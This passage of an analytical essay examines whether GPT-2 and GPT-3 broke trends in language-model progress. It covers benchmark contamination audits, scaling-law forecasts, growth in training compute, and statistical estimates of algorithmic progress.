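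On LAMBADA, Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2's perplexity was about 2 points better on passages with more than 15% overlap with its training data, but only about one passage in 200 had that much. When they excluded every passage with any overlap, perplexity rose from 8.6 to 8.7 and accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

### The benchmarks GPT-3 lost

OpenAI tried to keep test text out of GPT-3's training data. Brown and colleagues searched that data for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a test set, and removed each match along with a 200-character stretch around it. They had first tried deleting the whole document, but this could remove an entire book because a Wikipedia article in a test set quoted one line of it. The final filter had a bug that made it fail on long documents such as books. They discovered the bug after training, and retraining would have cost too much.

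"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" measures how much overlap with the training data affected GPT-3's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it marks an example as "dirty" if the example shares a word sequence of a set length with the training data. That length is usually 13 words, but it is shorter for benchmarks with short examples. The paper then compares GPT-3's scores on the remaining clean examples and on the whole benchmark.

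This did not work for WikiText-103, because hardly any clean text was left. GPT-3's training data contained almost all of the four Wikipedia-based benchmarks on which OpenAI had tested GPT-2, and almost all of the Children's Book Test, which draws on old novels. Brown and colleagues had intended to report these scores but dropped them, along with the One Billion Word score.

Training on Wikipedia affects scores even when the test articles are left out of the training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text, without changing the total amount of training data, lowered a 1.3-billion-parameter model's WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, a difference of 0.39 nats. Megatron-LM, which was also trained on Wikipedia, beat GPT-2 on WikiText-103 by 0.48 nats, and much of that gap may have come from the data.

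Whether this counts as contamination depends partly on the definition. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test examples, rewordings with the same meaning, and text from the same source as the test. If text from the same source counts, every record-holding model that was trained on a benchmark's own training set was deliberately contaminated.

### How safe is the Penn Treebank score?

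Brown and colleagues kept Penn Treebank because its text is older than the modern internet, and it became their main test of ordinary prediction. They published no overlap count for it. The text's age plausibly limits its overlap with training data, and the 0.88% overlap with WebText, GPT-2's training set, supports this. But researchers can post copies of old benchmarks online, and GPT-3 trained on far more of the web than GPT-2 did. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, reports that larger models are more sensitive to contamination, so the reassuring results of GPT-2's overlap audit don't necessarily apply to GPT-3.

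Most of GPT-3's 0.56-nat gain is probably genuine, however. For contamination to account for half of it, GPT-3 would need to have memorized about 8% of the test text, roughly ten times the share that overlapped with WebText. An actual count would be better evidence than this estimate.

Outsiders probably cannot supply one, because OpenAI has not published GPT-3's training data. They would have to infer contamination from the model's behavior, such as suspiciously high probabilities on the test text. According to *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026), recent evidence suggests that such signals may become much less informative for models trained on enormous collections of text. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) adds that small changes in wording can change the result.

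### LAMBADA and the missing effect

The overlap on LAMBADA was large and real. The audit marked 2,209 of the 5,153 test passages as dirty, or 43%. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which introduced a model called T0, mistakenly gives the figure as 57%, which is the share of clean passages. The overlap probably occurred because the filter failed on books, and LAMBADA's passages come from novels. Google's *GLaM* (2021) used a similar method and found 22% of LAMBADA's passages in its own training data.

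Despite this, GPT-3 did almost as well on the clean passages:

| GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA | All passages | Dirty | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank format | 86.4% | 86.9% | 86.0% |
| Without blanks | 77.8% | 78.5% | 77.2% |

(These come from a separate run, so the figures without blanks differ slightly from the published zero-shot score of 76.2%.)

In the T0 paper, the base model scored 6.2%, against 72.5% for a GPT-3 model of similar size. T0 itself scored higher than its base model but still below GPT-3, and the paper attributes some of this remaining gap to contamination. But part of the gap came from the version of the text, since changing the version alone raised T0's score from 27.8% to 40.5%. The audit also gives little support for a large contamination effect.

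Brown and colleagues acknowledged that their method could miss a benefit from memorization if the clean passages happened to be easier than the dirty ones. They thought this unlikely because the differences were close to zero on so many benchmarks and looked the same for their small models, which can't memorize much.

A more recent study, *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), measured the benefit of exposure without this weakness. Singh created 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers, where the right one could be worked out only with a private fact. Singh then trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that every task was tested both with and without exposure. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. It still helped after Singh reworded the tasks.

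These figures don't apply directly to LAMBADA, because Singh's models were trained on each fact 64 times (32 times in each of two formats), while GPT-3 was trained on its book collections about twice at most. But they can be used for a pessimistic estimate. If GPT-3 gained 10.7 points on every dirty passage, its overall score would be 4.6 points too high, and it would still hold the record by 3.6 points instead of its reported 8.2-point zero-shot lead over Turing-NLG. Contamination on that scale seems unlikely, and the audit would have missed it only if the dirty passages were about 9 points harder than the clean ones.

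Both OpenAI audits checked only for matching words. Current audits often search by meaning as well, as *IronLLM* (2026) does for part of its training data, because a reworded question can give away an answer. Paraphrases matter less for perplexity, which depends on the exact words. If the training data includes a paraphrase of a news story, it may help the model predict the name of the person who resigned, but the model still has to predict the reporter's wording.

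### Errors large enough to matter

The scoring choices above would affect GPT-2's results as follows. The Penn Treebank column uses the 2014–2018 trend, except in the dynamic evaluation row, and assumes that effects measured on WikiText are about the same size on Penn Treebank.

| Scoring of GPT-2 and its rivals | Years ahead of trend on Penn Treebank | Result on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.6 | Record by 0.05 nats |
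| GPT-2's loss left per token | 4.1 | Record by 0.31 nats |
| No de-tokenizers | 0.6 to 1.1 | No record |
| Separate blocks, if OpenAI used overlapping windows | 0.3 | No record |
| No dynamic evaluation for older models | 2.4 | Unchanged |
| No credit for text overlapping with WebText | 1.4 | Record probably stands |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* treats such inconsistencies as a minor problem. It estimates that better algorithms lower perplexity by about 10% a year, more than yearly changes in scoring habits could plausibly explain. This is a good defense of a trend fitted to hundreds of scores over a decade, where many of the errors cancel out, but it helps less with a single record. A 10% error in perplexity is about 0.1 nats, twice GPT-2's margin on WikiText-103, so that record can't show whether GPT-2 was slightly ahead of its rivals or slightly behind.

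None of these errors could hide or create a ten-year jump on Penn Treebank. GPT-2 would have needed a perplexity of about 12 to be ten years ahead, and even the per-token mistake would only lower its perplexity to about 26. GPT-3's lead over GPT-2's pace would disappear only if its true perplexity were about 30 instead of 20.50. The same mistake would raise it only to 28.

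## Loss against training compute, and how fast compute grew

GPT-3 came about three years ahead of GPT-2's pace on Penn Treebank, but took roughly 260 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. OpenAI had already measured how loss falls as compute grows, and GPT-3 did about as well as those measurements implied, or slightly worse. The amount of compute was unusual, because between mid-2018 and mid-2020 training compute grew several times faster for the largest language models than for the largest AI systems in general. GPT-3 was only one of several steps in that growth.

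### Counting the operations

For each token it processes, a Transformer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, so for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens,

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Training GPT-3 took about 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Brown and colleagues published this figure along with similar ones for other models. They left out the attention operation, which usually accounts for less than 10% of the total. The figure equals 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit OpenAI often uses that is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP.

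GPT-2's compute is less certain, because Radford and colleagues did not report how long they trained it. A reasonable guess is that it trained for as many steps as the models in OpenAI's next set of experiments, which normally ran for 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens in all. GPT-2 used the same number of tokens per step, so its training would have taken about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or 14 petaflop/s-days. The true figure could easily be half or double that.

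### The scaling law of January 2020

Those experiments led to a formula for loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's data with 23 billion tokens. They published the results four months before GPT-3.

They recorded each model's loss throughout training. A small model does best on a small budget because each step is cheap, but it soon stops improving much. A larger model costs more per step and learns more from each token, so with enough compute it overtakes the small one. Every budget therefore has a best model size, and the law describes the loss at that size:

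$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}, \qquad C_c = 3.1 \times 10^{8} \text{ petaflop/s-days}.$$

The loss is in nats per token. The value of $C_c$ depends on how the text is split into tokens, so it has no deeper meaning. The important number is the exponent, which is very small. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%, and a hundredfold increase lowers it by about a fifth ($100^{-0.05} \approx 0.79$). A hundredfold increase from GPT-2's estimated compute would lower the loss from 2.33 to 1.85 nats per token, and perplexity from about 10 to 6.4.

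Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. By their fit, the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute, so with 100 times the compute, the best model would be about 29 times as large and trained on only about 3.5 times as many tokens. Brown and colleagues wrote that they followed this analysis for GPT-3, training much larger models on many fewer tokens than usual.

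The details of a Transformer's design had little effect on its loss. A wide model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's shape, which has 48 layers. Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM made more difference, because LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did but predicted later ones less well. Since GPT-3 kept almost all of GPT-2's design, a large gain from architecture alone would have been surprising.

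### GPT-3's loss on the curve

OpenAI used the eight sizes of GPT-3 to test the law well beyond the range of the original experiments. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and each trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of sources. Brown and colleagues plotted the models' loss against compute, together with that of six much smaller models, the smallest with about 100,000 parameters. They extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude and found "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law".

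This is good evidence that average loss did not depart sharply from the trend between GPT-2's scale and GPT-3's. But it is less precise than it looks, because the exponent is so small that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. A model with loss 2% below the curve would match a model on the curve with 1.5 times as much compute, and a model 5% below would match one with 2.8 times as much. A 2% gap is hard to see on a chart covering many orders of magnitude. But if GPT-3 had performed like a model with ten times its compute, its loss would have been 11% below the curve, which would have been obvious.

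The plot also shows loss on OpenAI's own held-out text, which resembles the training data. Records on public benchmarks are measured on other text, so they need a separate check.

### Predicting GPT-3's Penn Treebank score from GPT-2

GPT-2's four sizes scored 65.85, 47.33, 40.31 and 35.76 on Penn Treebank. A power law fitted to these scores predicts the score of a model of GPT-3's size without using GPT-3's own results.

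The simplest version uses only the two largest models. Their losses are 3.697 and 3.577 nats per word, and their sizes are 762 million and 1,542 million parameters. If loss is proportional to $N^{-b}$, then

$$b = \frac{\ln(3.697/3.577)}{\ln(1542/762)} \approx 0.047.$$

GPT-3 is about 113 times as large as GPT-2. Raising 113 to the power −0.047 gives 0.80, so GPT-3's predicted loss is 0.80 times GPT-2's loss of 3.577, or 2.87 nats. That is a perplexity of 17.6, compared with GPT-3's actual 20.50.

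The answer depends on which models the fit includes and how one counts parameters. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and the positions in the text, because the trends were cleaner without them.

| GPT-2 models in the fit | Forecast, counting all parameters | Forecast, without embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| Three largest | 16.7 | 17.2 |
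| Two largest | 17.6 | 17.9 |

GPT-3 did worse than all six forecasts, by between 0.13 and 0.36 nats. The same method gives forecasts for perplexity on the last word of LAMBADA passages, where GPT-2's four sizes scored 35.13, 15.60, 10.87 and 8.63. With all parameters counted, these forecasts range from 2.3 to 3.0, and GPT-3 scored 3.00 zero-shot. GPT-3 did not beat a simple extrapolation from the GPT-2 models on either benchmark.

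GPT-2 didn't beat the trend set by its smaller versions either. A power law fitted to those three models predicts a Penn Treebank perplexity of 33.5 for the largest, and a line through just the middle two of the four sizes predicts 35.1. The largest model scored 35.76, worse than both predictions (lower is better). It set its record by being larger than the other versions.

### Why the forecast was too optimistic

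It would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-3 was a disappointment, because this kind of extrapolation has a built-in bias. A pure power law lets loss fall toward zero, and real text doesn't allow that. Kaplan and colleagues said so themselves, although they saw no sign that their models were getting close to the limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes the limit explicitly:

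$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the floor of the loss, and only the part above it follows a power law. The text presents the law as a description of a particular range of experiments, with no guarantee that it holds outside that range.

Four data points can't determine where the floor is, yet the forecast depends heavily on it. Fitting all four GPT-2 scores with different floors, and counting all parameters, gives:

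| Assumed floor (nats per word) | Forecast perplexity at 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 |
| 2.0 | 17.4 |
| 2.5 | 19.4 |
| 2.7 | 20.7 |
| 3.0 | 23.4 |

A trend with a loss floor of about 2.7 nats reproduces GPT-3's score. GPT-2's results had already suggested a floor, since each increase in model size helped less than the one before. The exponent was 0.076 for the first increase, 0.054 for the second and 0.047 for the third.

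The floor on Penn Treebank loss may be higher than the true unpredictability of English. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web text, and found that text unlike their training data added a roughly constant amount to the loss, whatever the model's size. Penn Treebank's placeholders and missing punctuation probably have a similar effect. Making the model larger won't remove any loss that comes from formatting that ordinary web text doesn't teach.

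DeepMind's Gopher models provide a check on the method. Rae and colleagues trained them all on the same number of tokens, so differences in the amount of training data can't distort the trend. A pure power law fitted to the four smallest models, which have up to 1.4 billion parameters, predicts a WikiText-103 perplexity of about 5 for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Gopher actually scored 8.12, which is 0.5 nats worse than predicted. GPT-3's shortfall is smaller than that, so it probably comes from the extrapolation rather than from GPT-3.

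The forecast also accounts only for size, even though GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in training text, training length and context length. Some of these differences should have helped GPT-3, but the new training text may not have, because books and a broad crawl of the web don't necessarily prepare a model for financial news from the 1980s.

The compute law gives a second forecast that avoids some of these difficulties. It predicts a loss on web text of 2.33 nats per token at GPT-2's estimated compute and 1.76 at GPT-3's, a fall of 0.57. If unfamiliar text adds a constant amount to the loss, the loss on Penn Treebank should also have fallen by 0.57 nats per token, or about 0.62 per word at WikiText-103's ratio of tokens to words. That would have lowered perplexity from GPT-2's 35.76 to about 19.

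The actual fall was 0.56 nats per word, to a perplexity of 20.50. Doubling or halving the guess for GPT-2's compute changes the predicted fall by about 0.09 nats per word, so the small shortfall from the forecast means little. This is probably the fairest of the forecasts, and anyone who knew how much compute GPT-3 would use could have made it in January 2020.

### Models of the same size on LAMBADA

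OpenAI published a Penn Treebank score only for the largest GPT-3, but it tested all eight sizes on LAMBADA, which allows a comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of nearly equal size. Two later families help show which results are unusual: DeepMind's Gopher models and the models in *Pythia* (2023), a suite built for studying how language models change with size and training.

| Approximate size | GPT-2, with stop-word filter | GPT-3, zero-shot | Gopher family | Pythia |
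|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120M to 160M | 46.0% | 42.7% | 41.2% | 36.8% |
| 350M to 410M | 55.5% | 54.3% | 51.9% | 50.0% |
| 760M to 1B | 60.1% | 60.4% | | 54.9% |
| 1.3B to 1.5B | 63.2% | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| 2.7B to 2.8B | | 67.1% | | 63.3% |
| 6.7B to 7.1B | | 70.3% | 68.5% | 65.7% |
| 12B to 13B | | 72.5% | | 68.4% |
| 175B to 280B | | 76.2% | 74.5% | |

Without the filter, the largest GPT-2 scored 52.7%, while a slightly smaller GPT-3 model scored 63.6%. The Gopher and Pythia models of about that size scored 62.1% and 59.2%, so GPT-2 is the outlier. The filter hides this difference, so GPT-2 and GPT-3 look nearly the same at each size, as if only scale separated them.

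Scale doesn't explain an 11-point improvement at the same size. The smaller GPT-3 model used about twice GPT-2's estimated training compute, which by the scaling law would lower the loss by only 3.4%. Training data is a more likely reason. LAMBADA consists of passages from novels, and GPT-3 trained on two collections of books, while GPT-2 trained only on web pages. GPT-3's training data also contained some of the test passages, but GPT-3 did about as well on the passages it hadn't trained on. GPT-3 could also use twice as much context, but this can't have mattered much for passages of about 75 words.

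Accuracy without a filter rose by 23.5 points from GPT-2 to the full GPT-3. About 11 of those points came at constant model size, and the other 12.6 came from increasing the parameter count from 1.3 billion to 175 billion.

GPT-3's lead over Turing-NLG, the Microsoft model that held the previous record, divides in a similar way. Turing-NLG took about $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train and got 68.0% of the words right. GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter version took $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ and got 70.3%, and the 13-billion version took $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ and got 72.5%. By interpolation, a GPT-3 model with Turing-NLG's compute would have scored about 71%. Of GPT-3's 8.2-point zero-shot lead, roughly 3 points therefore came from getting more out of the same compute, and 5 from using twenty times as much. Better data for this particular test may explain most of the 3 points.

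There is also no jump at the top of the GPT-3 series. Each doubling in parameters added about 2.4 points between 2.7 and 13 billion, but only one point between 13 and 175 billion. Few-shot accuracy also rose steadily at the largest sizes, from 79.1% at 6.7 billion parameters to 81.3% at 13 billion and 86.4% at 175 billion. It rose most sharply at much smaller sizes, from 40.4% at 350 million parameters to 63.2% at 760 million, and then from 57.0% at 1.3 billion, after a dip, to 78.1% at 2.7 billion.

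### How quickly language models got more compute

If GPT-3's scores were roughly what its compute implied, any break in the trend over time had to come mainly from growth in compute. The table lists the largest training runs of the period. It includes three models that are not next-word predictors like GPT-3, because they show how much compute the laboratories were willing to use for training on text. Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa fill in missing words, and Google's T5 turns one text into another.

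| Date | Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | 117M | | 0.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Oct 2018 | BERT-Large | 355M | 250B | 5.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5B | 131B (assumed) | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa-Large | 355M | 2,000B | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| Sept 2019 | Megatron-LM | 8.3B | 157B | 7.8 × 10²¹ |
| Oct 2019 | T5-11B | 11B | 1,000B | 3.3 × 10²² |
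| Feb 2020 | Turing-NLG | 17B | 157B | 1.6 × 10²² |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175B | 300B | 3.1 × 10²³ |

The figures for BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-3 come from Brown and colleagues. The figure for GPT-1, just under one petaflop/s-day, is OpenAI's estimate. The figures for GPT-2, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG are rougher estimates from the $6ND$ formula.

Parameter counts are a misleading measure of this growth. RoBERTa-Large was less than a quarter of GPT-2's size but probably took more than three times as much compute, because it trained on far more text. T5 was smaller than Turing-NLG but took twice as much compute, even though it uses only half its parameters on any one token. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any model before it. It took twenty times as much compute as Turing-NLG but less than ten times as much as T5.

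OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), the usual standard for judging growth in training compute, found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated growth of four to five times a year for 2010 to 2024. Compute for language models grew faster than either rate, rising nearly 4,000-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-3 in just under two years, or more than 60-fold a year.

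The AI Impacts measure can be applied to compute as well as to scores. The figures below show how far each increase was ahead of the two general trends, taking Epoch AI's trend as 4.5-fold growth a year.

| Increase | Growth in compute | Years ahead at OpenAI's 2018 rate | Years ahead at Epoch AI's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 14 times | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 260 times | 1.0 | 2.4 |
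| T5 to GPT-3 | 9.5 times | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Turing-NLG to GPT-3 | 20 times | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 equaled 2.4 extra years of growth at Epoch AI's rate, close to GPT-3's three-year lead over GPT-2's pace on Penn Treebank. The two figures are close partly by chance, since progress on Penn Treebank before 2019 didn't come from compute, but they show that an unusually fast rise in compute is large enough to account for an unusually early score.

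The rapid growth in training compute began before GPT-3. From GPT-1 to T5, compute grew about 400-fold in 16 months, or roughly 80-fold a year. GPT-3 then raised it by a factor of 9.5 in seven months, or about 40-fold a year. Extrapolating from the largest text models released by the end of 2019 would have predicted as much compute as GPT-3 used, or slightly more.

The rise in compute looks even steeper among models tested on the benchmarks. Baevski and Auli's best WikiText-103 model took about 540 processor-hours to train. Nvidia trained the 8.3-billion-parameter *Megatron-LM* on 512 processors, and each epoch (one round of training) took about two days. A single epoch therefore took about 25,000 processor-hours, more than forty times as many as Baevski and Auli's entire run.

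Language-model compute jumped between 2018 and 2020, though in several steps and at several companies. Language models were largely catching up with other AI systems. By OpenAI's estimate, AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017, had already used about half as much compute as GPT-3. Laboratories could afford training runs of that size well before anyone spent that much on predicting text. Compute could grow 60-fold a year only until language models reached the limit of what companies were spending on AI in general.

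### Does a jump in spending count?

Whether to call this a discontinuity depends partly on the definition. *A prior for technological discontinuities* suggests in passing that GPT-3 was perhaps a discontinuity for language models. A critic replied in the comments that it was close to a perfect example of continuous progress, because OpenAI noticed that loss followed a law, checked whether the law would continue to hold, and found that it did.

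Another participant answered that what mattered was how far GPT-3 lowered the best perplexity on large collections of internet text and how long it took to train, not the law or OpenAI's reasoning. On this view, a forecaster who expected a perplexity of 30 and got 20 was wrong, even if a formula could have given the right answer to someone who knew the budget.

The critic responded that if better results come from spending more along a predicted curve, then any discontinuity is in the spending, which "feels quite different from a technological discontinuity". One can study budgets and estimate how likely a sudden increase is. It would be much harder to anticipate a new idea that makes every unit of compute ten times as useful. The critic also doubted that GPT-3 was a jump even in spending, but allowed that there might have been one in 2018 or 2019.

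The objection to this was that several of the discontinuities AI Impacts found had come from sudden increases in investment. That seems right about the definition, since Grace counts a jump whatever its cause. The critic accepted this and asked only that people distinguish jumps caused by investment from other jumps.

The objector also thought that Ajeya Cotra's report forecasting AI progress mostly assumed, rather than argued, that spending would not jump. The objector could not remember Cotra examining whether any major actor might be secretly running a Manhattan Project for AI, or be open to starting one. The critic estimated that a project on that scale might cost a trillion dollars, 10,000 times the cost of the largest projects of the time, which was about $100 million. At the rate in *AI and Compute*, that increase equals slightly less than four years of growth, well short of AI Impacts'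 ten-year threshold.

This calculation is sensitive to the growth rate, because at Epoch AI's slower rate a 10,000-fold increase equals about six years of growth. It also measures the jump in compute rather than in results. By the scaling law, 10,000 times the compute would cut loss by 37%. Starting from GPT-3's score on Penn Treebank, loss would fall by 1.1 nats, or more than eight years of progress at the benchmark's 2014–2018 rate (assuming it didn't reach a floor first). An extreme increase in spending, far beyond GPT-3's, could therefore come close to a ten-year jump on a benchmark.

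The critic was mostly right on the facts. GPT-3's loss stayed near the curve, and its compute was in line with the growth of the previous year and a half. But the critic's passing concession about 2018 and 2019 deserves more weight, because spending on language models began to grow faster than the general trend in those years. Another commenter noticed a similar pattern in parameter counts, whose growth may have sped up around the time of Megatron-LM. The commenter also thought GPT-3 might have broken the trend again, since it was ten times the size of Turing-NLG and came only four months later. That second break looks smaller in the compute figures because they include T5.

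Heavy spending is also consistent with Matthew Barnett's impression that GPT-3 came a year or two early. He suggested in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* that OpenAI may have seen a chance to get two years ahead of everyone else by putting a great deal of compute into language models. At Epoch AI's rate of compute growth, the twentyfold gap in training compute between Turing-NLG and GPT-3 equals almost exactly two years of growth.

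## Statistical estimates of what drove progress

GPT-3 performed about as well as one would have predicted from OpenAI's earlier models, but those models share nearly the same design, so comparing them shows little about how much methods had improved since 2012. Researchers have estimated that improvement by fitting formulas to data on hundreds of models from different laboratories and years. The main study of this kind estimates that larger models and more training data account for about 95% of the progress from a leading 2018 Transformer to GPT-2, and about 93% of the progress to GPT-3. However, its formula assumes that methods improve at a steady rate, so it could easily miss a sudden improvement. Later experiments suggest that efficiency improved in large steps in 2017, before GPT-2, and in 2022, after GPT-3.

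### A scaling law with a date in it

For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues collected over 400 models with scores on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank. They found enough information to use about 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. Their formula for a model's loss is

$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha}\,e^{-g t} + B\,D^{-\beta}\,e^{-h t}.$$

$N$ is again the number of parameters, $D$ is the size of the training set, and $E$ is the floor of the loss. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited data. The constants $A$ and $B$ set how large these losses are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

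The new exponential factors depend on $t$, the model's publication date in years from a fixed starting point, so $g$ and $h$ measure how much each kind of loss shrinks per year when model size and data stay the same. In the paper's preferred version, $A$ and $B$ differ between benchmarks, and $E$, the minimum loss, is set to zero because the scores were too noisy to estimate it.

The fitted values are $\alpha = 0.068$, $\beta = 0.040$, $g = 0.004$ and $h = 0.036$. Being published a year later is therefore equivalent to having $e^{0.004/0.068} = 1.06$ times as many parameters and $e^{0.036/0.040} = 2.46$ times as much data. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so a year of better methods is equivalent to 2.6 times as much compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain.

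At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed score halves about every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of their data, which gave a median of 8.4 months and a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The combined gain is reasonably stable, but neither yearly term is distinguishable from zero on its own.

Even the estimate of the combined gain has since become less certain. The published conference version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. In 2026, Ho revisited the subject in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which estimates the gain at 3 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study for a gain of 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the original, narrower interval.

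The new interval is wide but still useful for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2 and used about 260 times as much training compute. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling counts equally.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over 15 months | Share of growth in effective compute due to more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (low end) | 1.7 times | 92% |
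| 3 times (central estimate) | 4 times | 80% |
| 64 times (high end) | 180 times | 52% |

Increased compute accounts for at least half of the growth across the whole interval. However, this calculation assumes that methods improved at their average rate during the short period between 2019 and 2020, and they may have improved faster or slower.

### How the study divides the credit

Dividing credit for an improvement is difficult when the causes interact. Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 40. Making it larger would lower this to 24, better methods would lower it to 34, and both together would lower it to 20. If size is counted first, it gets credit for 16 of the 20 points and methods for 4. If methods are counted first, they get credit for 6 points and size for 14.

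Shapley attribution, a technique from game theory, averages each cause's contribution over all possible orders of adding the causes. In this example, size gets 15 points, or 75% of the credit, and methods get 5. Ho and colleagues applied the technique to four causes: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters, and better use of data. The last column below combines the last two causes.

| From | To | Larger model | More data | Better methods |
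|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-2 | 42.9% | 32.5% | 24.6% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 18.9% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-2 | 65.8% | 21.2% | 13.0% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 64.1% | 25.2% | 10.7% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 4.9% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 7.2% |

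The 2018 Transformer is Baevski and Auli's, which set the WikiText-103 record that September. GPT-2 came only five months later, which largely explains why methods get just 4.9% of the credit. The formula assumes that methods improve only with time, so every model published in February 2019 is assigned the same five months of improvement.

These percentages would not show a breakthrough in GPT-2 even if there had been one. They divide up only the perplexity that the formula predicts for GPT-2, while a breakthrough would appear as a gap between that prediction and the perplexity GPT-2 actually achieved. The percentages also don't depend on the size of the improvement, which on WikiText-103 was at most 0.16 nats over Baevski and Auli's model.

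The formula can miss large improvements, such as the 2018 Transformer's. That model was only slightly larger than the gated convolutional network of December 2016 and learned from the same training text, yet its loss on WikiText-103 was 0.60 nats lower. At the rate of about 10% a year that Ho and colleagues estimate, better methods would have lowered the loss by only 0.18 nats over the 21 months between the two models. The steady trend leaves more than two-thirds of the improvement unexplained, and size and data don't account for the rest.

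### Tests for a change of pace

Ho and colleagues tested whether efficiency started to improve faster at some point. They let the yearly gain differ before and after a cut-off, and tried the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Efficiency improved faster after every cut-off, but the difference was very pronounced only for 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the Transformer. Because the difference was slight for the other cut-offs, they concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, though they warned that the test could miss weaker effects.

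The small differences at 2019 and 2020 are some evidence that GPT-2 and GPT-3 didn't begin a period of much faster improvement in methods. But the test is for a lasting change in the rate, so a single jump followed by progress at the old rate could barely affect the result. The same is true of a jump that came entirely from compute.

The formula's errors are also large compared with the margins by which GPT-2 and GPT-3 beat earlier records. When Ho and colleagues left models out of the fit and predicted their losses, the average squared error was about 0.049, so a typical prediction was off by roughly 0.22 nats. GPT-2 beat the previous record by 0.26 nats on Penn Treebank and by 0.05 on WikiText-103. Only GPT-3's gain of 0.56 nats on Penn Treebank clearly exceeds the typical error. Removing the yearly gains raises the typical error only to about 0.25 nats, so the dates contribute fairly little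 to the formula's accuracy.

The study finds that better methods accounted for a smaller share of progress in later models. Ho and colleagues thought it more likely that spending on compute had outpaced improvements in methods than that inventions after the Transformer mattered less or that invention in general had slowed. They doubted the latter two explanations because the yearly gain did not fall after 2018. They illustrated their view with a stylized sketch in which physical compute rises sharply around 2018 and 2019 and then returns to its earlier growth rate. The sketch fits the rapid growth in compute for the largest text models in those years.

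### What the Transformer contributed

Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's effect by adding a factor to the formula that allows Transformers a lower loss than other designs of the same size, data and date. The estimated reduction was 4.6%. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, achieving the same reduction with compute alone would take 7.2 times as much (interval 3.3 to 45.7), which is equivalent to nearly two years of progress in methods at the average rate.

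This estimate treats the Transformer's advantage in loss as the same percentage at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models to test whether such advantages stay constant. They began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. It needed 1.17 times as much compute with an older activation function, 1.44 times as much with an older way of encoding word positions, and 1.87 times as much with an older way of rescaling the network's internal signals.

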